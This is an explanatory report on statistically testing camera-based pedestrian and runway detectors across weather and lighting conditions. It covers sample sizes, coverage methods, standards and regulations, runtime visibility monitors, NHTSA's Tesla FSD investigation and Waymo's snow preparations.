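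Five kinds of weather (clear, fog, rain, falling snow, and snow on the ground) and three kinds of light (day, dusk and night) make 15 strata, which need 15 × 299 = 4,485 cases. That gives 95% confidence in each of the 15 claims separately. But if the detector's miss rate were exactly 1% in every stratum, it would have a 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%, chance of passing at least one by luck. For 95% confidence that all 15 claims hold together, the developer can divide the 5% risk by 15. Each stratum then needs ln(0.05/15) / ln 0.99 cases, which rounds up to 568, for a total of 8,520.

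The number of cases needed depends on the decision. A developer who adds to the ODD every condition in which the system passes needs 8,520 cases, because each addition is a separate chance to make a mistake. If a regulator approves the system only when it passes in all 15 conditions, 4,485 cases are enough. A system that is too weak in even one condition then has at most a 5% chance of approval, because it must pass in that condition too.

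Both totals are minimums, and a good detector would often fail such a test. One with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without a miss. A longer test can allow some misses and still establish a rate below 1%:

| Cases per condition | Misses allowed | Chance that a detector with a 0.5% miss rate passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 299 | 0 | 22% |
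| 473 | 1 | 32% |
| 628 | 2 | 39% |
| about 2,550 | 17 | 90% |

Testing 15 conditions with 2,550 cases each takes about 38,000 cases. A developer can avoid most of that testing only by building a detector that performs far better than the limit requires.

### Frames from the same drive

A camera running at 30 frames per second records 300 frames of one pedestrian in ten seconds. Those frames would satisfy the 299-case test if each counted as a separate case, but they all show the same person in the same coat and the same patch of fog. A detector that finds the person in the first frame will probably find the person in most of the others.

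A better unit is an encounter, meaning one pedestrian from first appearance until the car has passed. Encounters from the same drive still share the fog, the streets and any dirt on the windscreen. Survey statisticians handle this with the design effect. If each drive supplies m cases, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two cases from the same drive, then n cases are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

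independent ones. With 100 encounters per drive and a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 10.9. The developer then needs about 3,260 encounters from 33 drives to match 299 independent cases. Longer drives hardly help, because at this correlation no drive is ever worth more than 10 independent cases. Going by Walz and colleagues' figure of 12 occurrences of dense fog a year, a team at one location would need almost three years to record 33 separate ones. Several teams in different places would be quicker and would also sample more kinds of street.

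Landing data have the same problem with runways. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) warn in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* that thousands of images of one runway are too similar to each other and can lead to overfitting. But with only a few dozen per runway, the dataset may lack unusual angles and distances. Using more runways avoids both problems, though collecting the images is much cheaper with a virtual globe than with an aircraft.

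### Rare combinations

Some dangerous conditions occur only when several things coincide, such as low sun on wet snow. Suppose one pedestrian encounter in 2,000 happens in such glare. A fleet that records encounters at random then needs about 598,000 to collect 299 in that glare. A failure would also be hard to see in the weighted total, because even a detector that missed every pedestrian in this glare would add only 0.05 percentage points to its total miss rate. A team therefore has to seek out such conditions, for instance by driving towards the sun on the morning after a snowfall.

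A test can't run 299 cases for every combination of conditions. Five parameters, such as precipitation, fog, road surface, ambient light and the sun's position, with four levels each, have 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, which would take 306,176 cases. Combinatorial coverage reduces the number by requiring only that every pair of levels from different parameters occur together somewhere in the test. There are 160 such pairs and each combination contains 10, so 16 combinations with no repeated pair cover them all. The test then takes 4,784 cases.

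The saving relies on the assumption that failures depend on no more than two parameters at a time. Glare on wet snow needs a low sun, snow on the ground and a wet surface. If the test records these as three parameters, a set that covers every pair may leave this combination out. Covering every triple of levels takes 64 combinations, or 19,136 cases. In practice the sets are less regular because some combinations, such as a low sun at midnight, can't occur.

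Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, count all combinations instead and remove the irrelevant ones first. Their example is a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They proceed as follows:

1. They divide five quantities, such as the height difference and the time until the aircraft are closest, into intervals. This gives 55,296,000 combinations.
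2. They fix two of the quantities, the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advice, which leaves 192,000.
3. They remove combinations in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, or can't get close enough in the time left, which leaves 76,416.
4. They check which of these combinations occur in their recorded scenarios, and list the rest as new scenarios to run.

The recorded data had 1.97 million rows but covered only 2,001 of the 76,416 combinations, or 2.62%. Stefani and colleagues had not designed those scenarios for coverage, so the low figure is unsurprising, but it shows that a large dataset can have little variety.

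For weather, the same method would remove snowfall at 25°C as impossible. Removing something merely rare, like glare on wet snow, would need the certification authority's consent. The method needs only one data point to count a combination as covered. Stefani and colleagues note that this shows someone tested the combination, not that the system behaved correctly in it. A developer still needs the sample sizes above to claim a miss rate.

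### Levels of severity

Splitting rain or fog into levels creates more strata but can reduce the number of test cases needed. If a detector only gets worse as fog thickens, a pass in the thickest fog of the ODD also covers thinner fog, so the developer can concentrate test cases at the thickest level. First-failure testing, the gradual increase in strength that Pettersen and Zhu used, can help find where to set the ODD's fog limit.

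The assumption needs checking with some cases at each lighter level, because harm doesn't always grow steadily as conditions get heavier. It didn't with Pettersen and Zhu's snow filter, and a light drizzle may smear a dirty windscreen that heavy rain would wash clean.

The levels should be physical measurements where possible, such as "visibility of 100 to 200 m" rather than "heavy fog". A driver, a weather station or another laboratory can then check whether a condition belongs to the stratum.

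### What a passed test leaves open

A detector that passes separate tests in rain and snow may still fail in sleet, and one that passes by day and at night may still fail when a car leaves a bright street for a dark tunnel. Conditions that nobody listed, such as wildfire smoke or volcanic ash, have no test of their own. The results also apply only to the tested version of the network, behind the tested camera and windscreen.

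More test cases narrow these gaps but can't close them. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) cites EASA for the point that no finite test set can certify correct behaviour across all of a large input space. The paper's solution works for collision avoidance, where a table already holds the right advice for every combination of a few numbers. A neural network compresses the table, software compares the two at every entry, and a smaller table stores the entries the network gets wrong. The network was right for at least 97% of the data, and the combined system is right for every entry. Nobody can do this for a camera, because no table lists the right answer for every possible image.

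A developer can at least describe which conditions the data come close to. Experts usually write the ODD first, and Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, argue that the result is often incomplete. The range of each parameter may be obvious, but how the parameters affect each other is hard to write down, especially when weather is involved. Their method derives the ODD from recorded conditions instead. Each recorded condition i gives any new condition x an affinity αᵢ(x), which is 1 if the two are identical and falls towards 0 with distance. The combined affinity is

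α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − αᵢ(x))

and x belongs to the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold.

For example, suppose the recordings contain rain of 5 and 15 mm per hour, and the affinity falls to 0.61 at a distance of 5 mm per hour. Rain of 10 mm per hour is 5 from both recordings, so its combined affinity is 1 − 0.39 × 0.39 = 0.85. For rain of 30 mm per hour, it is about 0.01. With a threshold of 0.5, the ODD would include rain of 10 mm per hour and exclude rain of 30. This method clearly determines whether to include conditions between the strata, but it measures only closeness to the data, so a detector could still fail at 10 mm per hour after passing at 5 and 15.

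### How standards list weather and light

Two standards for automated driving offer a common vocabulary for the ODD. BSI PAS 1883, a British specification, divides the ODD into scenery, environmental conditions (including weather and light) and dynamic elements such as other traffic. According to Cappi and colleagues, the international standard ISO 34503 distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, the real conditions a system may meet. Developers should match the ODD to those conditions as closely as they can, and must make sure the system is switched off outside the ODD. The standard also promotes scenario-based safety assessment.

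A list like this mainly helps a tester notice omissions. It doesn't specify how many cases to test or what miss rate is acceptable, both of which depend on what a miss would cause.

Cappi and colleagues show how a developer turns such a list into a dataset for runway detection, using the first LARD dataset:

1. They define the approach by six parameters with ranges, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 m to 5.6 km) and a roll of up to 10° to either side.
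2. They restrict the task to runways with the standard striped threshold marking, fully visible, with only one runway on which the aircraft could be landing.
3. They translate the conditions into properties of the image. Weather, for instance, becomes ranges of contrast and brightness, and their distribution may differ between airports such as Toulouse and Montreal.
4. They sort what the image shows by how much it should matter. A detector may rely on the runway's outline and markings. It may use tyre marks but has to work without them, and seasonal colours around the runway should make no difference.
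5. They check the data for suitable sources, completeness, representativeness and correct labels.

The researchers limited the ODD to clear daylight because Google Earth Studio couldn't render bad weather or realistic night scenes. The stated domain accurately describes the data, but an ODD chosen this way can depend more on what was easy to render than on what pilots need.

Completeness and representativeness can conflict. A dataset is complete if it covers the whole operational design domain. To be representative, it must also match the specified distribution of each parameter. If that distribution follows real flights, the dataset will contain few images of rare weather. A developer can resolve the conflict by testing each condition with enough cases, then weighting the results by how often each condition occurs in real flights.

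### Euro NCAP's robustness layers

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) publishes safety ratings for new cars. Its 2026 protocol adds "robustness layers" to the standard tests of automatic braking, because a car that brakes well on a test track by day may do much worse on a real road at night. Perez, Aparicio and colleagues, in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, list the layers that concern perception:

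- rain, fog, dirt, ice and humidity
- darkness of 1 lux, sun glare and headlight glare
- clutter, such as traffic signs or people standing nearby
- vehicles of a different type, colour or shape

Other layers vary how the target moves or how the driver behaves before the collision.

In the standard tests, the carmaker predicts the result for each combination of speed and point of impact, and the testers check a random selection. If the predictions were wrong for 10% of the combinations, ten random checks would reveal at least one error about 65% of the time.

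Perez and colleagues measured how the layers affect the sensors by fitting a saloon car with a production radar and a camera with built-in recognition software. They drove towards target cars on a test track and compared the sensors' output with satellite positioning accurate to 2 cm. For each distance band, they calculated the share of readings in which the sensor detected the target. This measure shows losses of range that average precision can hide.

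Night had the largest effect of all the layers tested. The camera detected the target less often in the dark and estimated its distance and speed less accurately, while the radar wasn't noticeably affected. A change in the target's heading also reduced the camera's detection rate at 100 to 150 m. For cars crossing the road, neither sensor usually detected the target early enough for the effect of any layer to be judged.

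Perez and colleagues conclude that carmakers can meet most of the new requirements by recalibrating the control software, without buying more accurate sensors. This conclusion fits the small effects of target movement better than the large effect of night, since control software can't brake for a car that the camera hasn't detected. Combining the camera with radar may help, but Perez and colleagues tested the two separately.

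They also left out rain, fog and glare, because Euro NCAP assesses those layers with data from public roads. These data come from real weather, but nobody controls how thick the fog is or how many pedestrians appear in it. The sample-size problem is therefore greatest in the layers where track tests are hardest to arrange.

### Aviation rules

The European rules on trustworthy AI in aviation are still a proposal. EASA published it in November 2025 as NPA 2025-07, and the comment period ended in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency had not responded to the comments by September. The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them, and a second proposal is to apply the first one's general standards to individual areas of aviation.

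EASA's existing guidance comes closest to requiring tests in each condition. Stefani and colleagues quote its anticipated means of compliance, which calls for "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set" with the necessary completeness and representativeness. They point out that the guidance does not specify how to demonstrate this. A landing system with haze in its ODD therefore needs test data collected in haze, but the developer and the agency have to agree on how much. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants whether their evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how they will detect a drop in performance after deployment.

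The industry standard that would fill in some of the detail is also unfinished. SAE International and the European organisation EUROCAE are writing it together as ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists it as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. A presentation of the seventh draft in August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave the target as June 2026.

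According to Cappi and colleagues, the standard will require the developer to describe the ODD as parameters, such as weather, with ranges and, where applicable, distributions. The developer must also consider unusual data, such as edge cases and outliers. The developer is therefore responsible for deciding which weather conditions to list.

The standard's first issue will apply only to networks that developers train on labelled data and don't change in service. Aviation components are graded from A (failure could be catastrophic) to E (failure has no effect on safety), and the draft goes no higher than C. The runway alignment system that Paul and colleagues examined is level A, so its developer couldn't use the standard, however well the network performed at night.

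### The US night test for pedestrian braking

A binding US rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, treats darkness separately. It requires new cars and light trucks to have automatic emergency braking, and they must detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness and avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph (100 km/h), according to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, gives carmakers until 1 September 2029 to comply, and small-volume manufacturers a year longer, in its amendment *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024).

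A separate requirement for darkness stops a carmaker from offsetting poor braking at night with good braking by day. But the daylight and darkness requirements cover light but not weather, so passing both doesn't show whether the car would stop for a pedestrian in rain at night.

A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Magnus White and Safe Streets for Everyone Act of 2026* (2026), would extend the rule to cyclists, motorcyclists and other vulnerable road users, in daylight and low light. It would also require detection across the full range of skin tones and of colours of clothing and protective gear. Each of these requirements multiplies the number of strata. Three kinds of road user, two kinds of light and three shades of clothing already make 18 strata, and showing a miss rate below 1% in each would take a total of 5,382 cases without a miss.

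## Recognising poor visibility while driving or flying

A car that has passed its tests in fog with 100 m of visibility may drive into thicker fog where visibility is 40 m. The system then has to detect that conditions are outside its operational design domain (ODD) and respond in time. It can warn the driver, slow down, hand over control or stop. A landing aircraft can't stop, but the pilot can climb away and either try again or land elsewhere.

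Slowing down leaves more time for all the other responses. With the braking figures used earlier for a wet road (half a second of delay, then 5 m/s²), a car that detects obstacles at 100 m can stop for them from about 105 km/h. The limit falls to 72 km/h if it detects them only at 50 m, and to about 49 km/h at 25 m.

Handing over to a person takes longer. Suppose the driver needs four seconds to look up, understand the scene and start braking. At 90 km/h the car covers 100 m in that time and another 62.5 m while braking. If the system detects obstacles only at 50 m, a warning about an obstacle comes far too late, so the system has to warn the driver about the fog itself, before it detects any obstacle.

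### Kinds of monitor

A runtime monitor is software that estimates, during operation, whether the perception system is still reliable.

| Monitor | Input | Output | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weather classifier | camera image, sometimes a rain sensor or forecast | a label such as "fog" | the detector may work well in thin fog and fail in thick fog with the same label |
| Image-quality measure | brightness, contrast or sharpness | a number | a plain grey wall also has low contrast |
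| Out-of-distribution score | the image or properties calculated from it | distance from the training data | an unfamiliar image may still be easy |
| Predictive uncertainty | the network's features or output | an expected error | the estimate is often too low in unfamiliar conditions |
| Sensor disagreement | results from two or more sensors | a mismatch | the sensors can be wrong together |

Every monitor has a miss rate, the share of dangerous situations in which it gives no alarm, and a false-alarm rate, the share of safe situations in which it gives one. Because poor visibility is rare, even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate can give more false alarms than justified ones. Suppose visibility is poor in 100 of 20,000 minutes of driving, and a monitor gives an alarm in 95% of those minutes and in 2% of the others. It gives 95 justified alarms and 398 false ones. Only about one alarm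 in five is justified, so drivers may learn to ignore them. A stricter alarm threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

### Three monitors for a runway detector

Dario and colleagues combined a runway detector with three monitors and tested them on 2,212 rendered images of 79 runways that were not in the training data:

- The position monitor uses the aircraft's position and attitude to check whether it is inside the approach cone defined in the ODD.
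- The image monitor calculates brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. It rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
- The model monitor runs after the detector. It compares values from the network's last layer with the ranges they had for correct detections in training, and rejects results outside those ranges.

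The researchers counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway or drew a false box, which happened in 20.2% of the images. They give each monitor's results as shares of all images. Dividing these by the share of wrong or correct results gives the rates in the table. The miss rate is 100% minus the share of errors caught.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | Error rate in accepted images |
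| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Model | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would reject equal shares of wrong and correct results. The position and image monitors barely do better. Together, the three monitors catch almost half of the errors, but they reject 41% of all images, and the error rate among the images they accept falls by only 2.5 percentage points. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors like these leave the system available too rarely for safety-critical use.

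The position monitor keeps the system within the limits for which the developer tested it, but it can't detect fog because fog doesn't change the aircraft's position. The researchers therefore tested only the other two monitors on images with artificial fog.

| Fog | Detector's error rate | Image monitor: errors caught | Image monitor: correct results rejected | Model monitor: errors caught | Model monitor: correct results rejected |
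| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light | 24% | 37% | 41% | 21% | 10% |
| Medium | 26% | 76% | 79% | 22% | 12% |
| Heavy | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |

The image monitor recognises fog well. In heavy fog it rejects 95% of the images, which is right if the ODD excludes fog. But the detector is still correct on 71% of those images, and the monitor can't distinguish them from the rest. It also fails on some other kinds of image damage. With a medium blur like that of frosted glass, the detector is wrong on 39% of the images, and the monitor catches only 16% of those errors. A wet or icy lens might cause similar problems.

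The model monitor misses 73% of the errors in heavy fog. This may be partly because it checks values belonging to predicted boxes, so it has nothing to check when the detector draws none. During a landing, a missing box is a warning because the runway must be ahead. On a road, a missing box doesn't reveal a missed pedestrian, because the detector also draws no box when the road is empty.

### Predictive uncertainty during landing

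Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained networks to estimate the position of each runway corner along with a standard deviation σ, which describes the likely error. If the actual error in a coordinate is e, its contribution to the training penalty is, apart from a constant,

e²/(2σ²) + ln σ

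For an error of 2 pixels, the penalty is 7.3 if σ is 0.5 pixels, 1.2 if σ is 2, and 2.3 if σ is 10, so training discourages both overconfidence and excessive caution.

The three networks had average errors of 0.5 to 0.8 pixels on images from the first LARD dataset. For the one network examined further, the values of σ were about 20% too small. The results could be worse at an unfamiliar airport, because Valentin and colleagues split the images into training and validation sets at random, which lets a network train on near-copies of its validation images. Dario and colleagues avoided this by keeping all images of a runway in the same set.

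A network can also be confidently wrong in conditions it has never met. Valentin and colleagues therefore added a check adapted from satellite navigation, where receivers use it to find faulty satellite measurements:

1. Software finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four predicted corners, giving less weight to corners with a large σ.
2. It calculates where the real corners would appear in the image from that position.
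3. It divides the remaining differences by σ, squares them and adds them up, with a correction for the fact that the position was itself fitted to the corners.
4. It rejects the result if the sum exceeds a threshold.

Four corners have eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns, which leaves two independent checks. If the values of σ are right, the sum exceeds a threshold k by chance with probability exp(−k/2), so a threshold of 9.2 gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the values of σ are overconfident and the true errors are 20% larger, the rate rises to exp(−9.2 / (2 × 1.2²)), or about 4%.

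In one failure, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close, and no aircraft position fits the resulting corners. The researchers created the same error in all the validation images, and the check clearly separated these cases from the normal ones. The researchers don't give a miss rate and didn't test the check in fog.

Smaller errors that are consistent with each other are harder to detect. If haze makes the whole runway look slightly smaller, the corners match what an aircraft slightly further away would see, and the result passes the check. A parallel runway of the same size would also pass. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check gets weaker as the errors in the corners become more correlated. It also gets more lenient when σ correctly increases in haze, so the system needs a separate limit on σ.

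### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes, but the driver must supervise it at all times. NHTSA is investigating whether FSD recognises poor visibility and warns the driver soon enough.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) is an investigation that began on 17 October 2024 and covers an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles. It lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one crash the car killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury.

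On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, number EA26002. The agency must take this step before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) now covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, still with one death. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

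Tesla began to move from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. It then introduced a degradation detection system meant to recognise when conditions impair the cameras and alert the driver. A car with radar could also compare the two sensors, and a vehicle that appears only on the radar would suggest a problem with the camera. Comparing one camera with another is a much weaker check when the same glare or fog affects both.

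In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA also learned from Tesla's answers of further crashes in similar surroundings. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These are the agency's findings so far, and the defect remains an allegation.

Tesla started developing an update to the system on 28 June 2024, one day after reporting the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, but that doesn't necessarily mean it would have prevented them. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

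Tesla also said in April 2025 that a capability it calls direct photon counting eliminates the degradation caused by glare. If, as the name suggests, the network uses raw sensor readings instead of a processed picture, it could keep detail that the processing discards. But it couldn't recover detail from saturated pixels or restore the light that fog and dust scatter.

### What NHTSA asked Tesla

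Many of the questions in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent on 2 July, concern measurements that a developer would need in order to judge any visibility monitor. The agency asked for:

- the greatest distances at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, with the severity where known
- the time from when an obscured area comes into view until the system recognises it, alerts the driver and disengages
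- the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms, correct non-alarms and misses for two versions of the visibility monitor
- the number of training and test examples with fog, glare or airborne dust

The letter also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A less intrusive alert would make false alarms less annoying, but a driver could more easily overlook a justified one. Another question is whether changes that reduced false braking in poor visibility caused more misses.

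NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility excludes conditions that the car can deal with. The letter gives general rain and darkness as examples, because wipers and headlights may be able to handle them. The investigation therefore doesn't cover all the conditions in which detectors lose accuracy.

The agency also wants to know how well Tesla's public statements match what the system can do. Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". But a footnote on Tesla's website states that FSD requires active supervision and doesn't make the car autonomous. Drivers who believe the first two statements may be less ready to take over in fog. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its assessment of what drivers expect.

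Another request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it relevant to the limits of a camera-only system, but the letter doesn't describe the document's argument, so the title is weak evidence of Tesla's views.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but on 6 August NHTSA (2026) gave the company until 23 September to answer the question about false braking. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported further deaths in crashes involving FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's older driver assistance system. These deaths can't simply be added to the one in EA26002, because a crash with the system switched on may have nothing to do with visibility. Hill and Parkinson also questioned how much the public can learn from redacted federal records.

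Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles don't give a crash rate for poor visibility. The count may be too low, because Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. The distance driven in fog or glare is also missing. Even a complete answer to NHTSA wouldn't supply it, because the agency asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by weather.

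### Waymo's preparations for snow

Waymo's cars have no driver to warn, so the system has to continue safely, stop, or stay off the road in bad weather. *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes how Waymo is preparing for snow. Its cars have heating elements and an automatic cleaning system to keep the sensors clear. According to Waymo, the software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road, and reduces speed when the tyres lose grip. Each car also shares weather data with the rest of the fleet in its city, so one car could alert others before they reach an icy street.

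Waymo tests on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation. It says it will set clear rules for when its cars operate, based on local conditions. Such rules can keep a car out of a forecast snowstorm, but the car still needs its own monitor to detect a sudden whiteout.

All of this is Waymo's own description, which includes no detection distances, miss rates or false-alarm rates in snow. The main figure is "tens of thousands of miles" of driving in snowy conditions, less than a thousandth of the more than 100 million autonomous miles Waymo reports overall. Even 50,000 snowy miles without a crash would show, with 95% confidence, only that the crash rate is below about one per 17,000 miles, which is far too weak for a comparison with human drivers.

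These documents also can't show whether Waymo's system handles poor visibility better than Tesla's. NHTSA selected crashes in which something went wrong, while Waymo describes what its system is designed to do. A fair comparison would need the same measurements from both companies, taken in the same conditions.

### Using service data to improve the tests

A large fleet drives through more weather than any test team can, but mileage alone doesn't show how well the system works in fog. In one of the posts that NHTSA lists, Tesla says its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or over 200 million miles a day, yet the company could not consistently identify its own relevant crashes. An operator first has to record the conditions independently of the monitor it wants to check. Weather stations can supply visibility readings, and the sun's position can be calculated from the time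 and place.

The operator then has to review periods without an alarm as well as periods with one. Suppose weather stations report fog during 100,000 minutes of driving, and the monitor gives an alarm in 60,000 of them. Reviewers check 500 random minutes with an alarm and 500 without, and find that visibility was too poor for the system in 450 of the first group and 50 of the second. Scaling up these results gives an estimated 54,000 dangerous minutes caught and 4,000 missed, a miss rate of about 7%. Reviewing only the minutes with alarms would have let them estimate the false alarms but not the misses.

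Recordings can also show how far ahead the detector works. If a car first detects a pedestrian at 20 m, software can trace the pedestrian back through earlier frames to 50 m. Repeating this for many pedestrians gives a detection distance for each level of visibility. This method leaves out anyone the car never detected, so some cars should also carry lidar or radar, or reviewers should search a sample of the video by hand.

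Service data can still make a system look better than it is. If drivers take over as soon as fog thickens, the recordings with the system in control contain mostly thin fog. The operator can reduce this bias by running the detector in the background while a person drives.

Developers can calculate an overall miss rate by weighting the rate in each condition by the number of pedestrians encountered in it. If failures cluster in low sun on wet roads, developers can make that combination a separate test stratum. If the detection distance is shorter than expected, they can lower the permitted speed or narrow the ODD. They will also want to train on the failures, but they should reserve recordings from some drives and places for testing.
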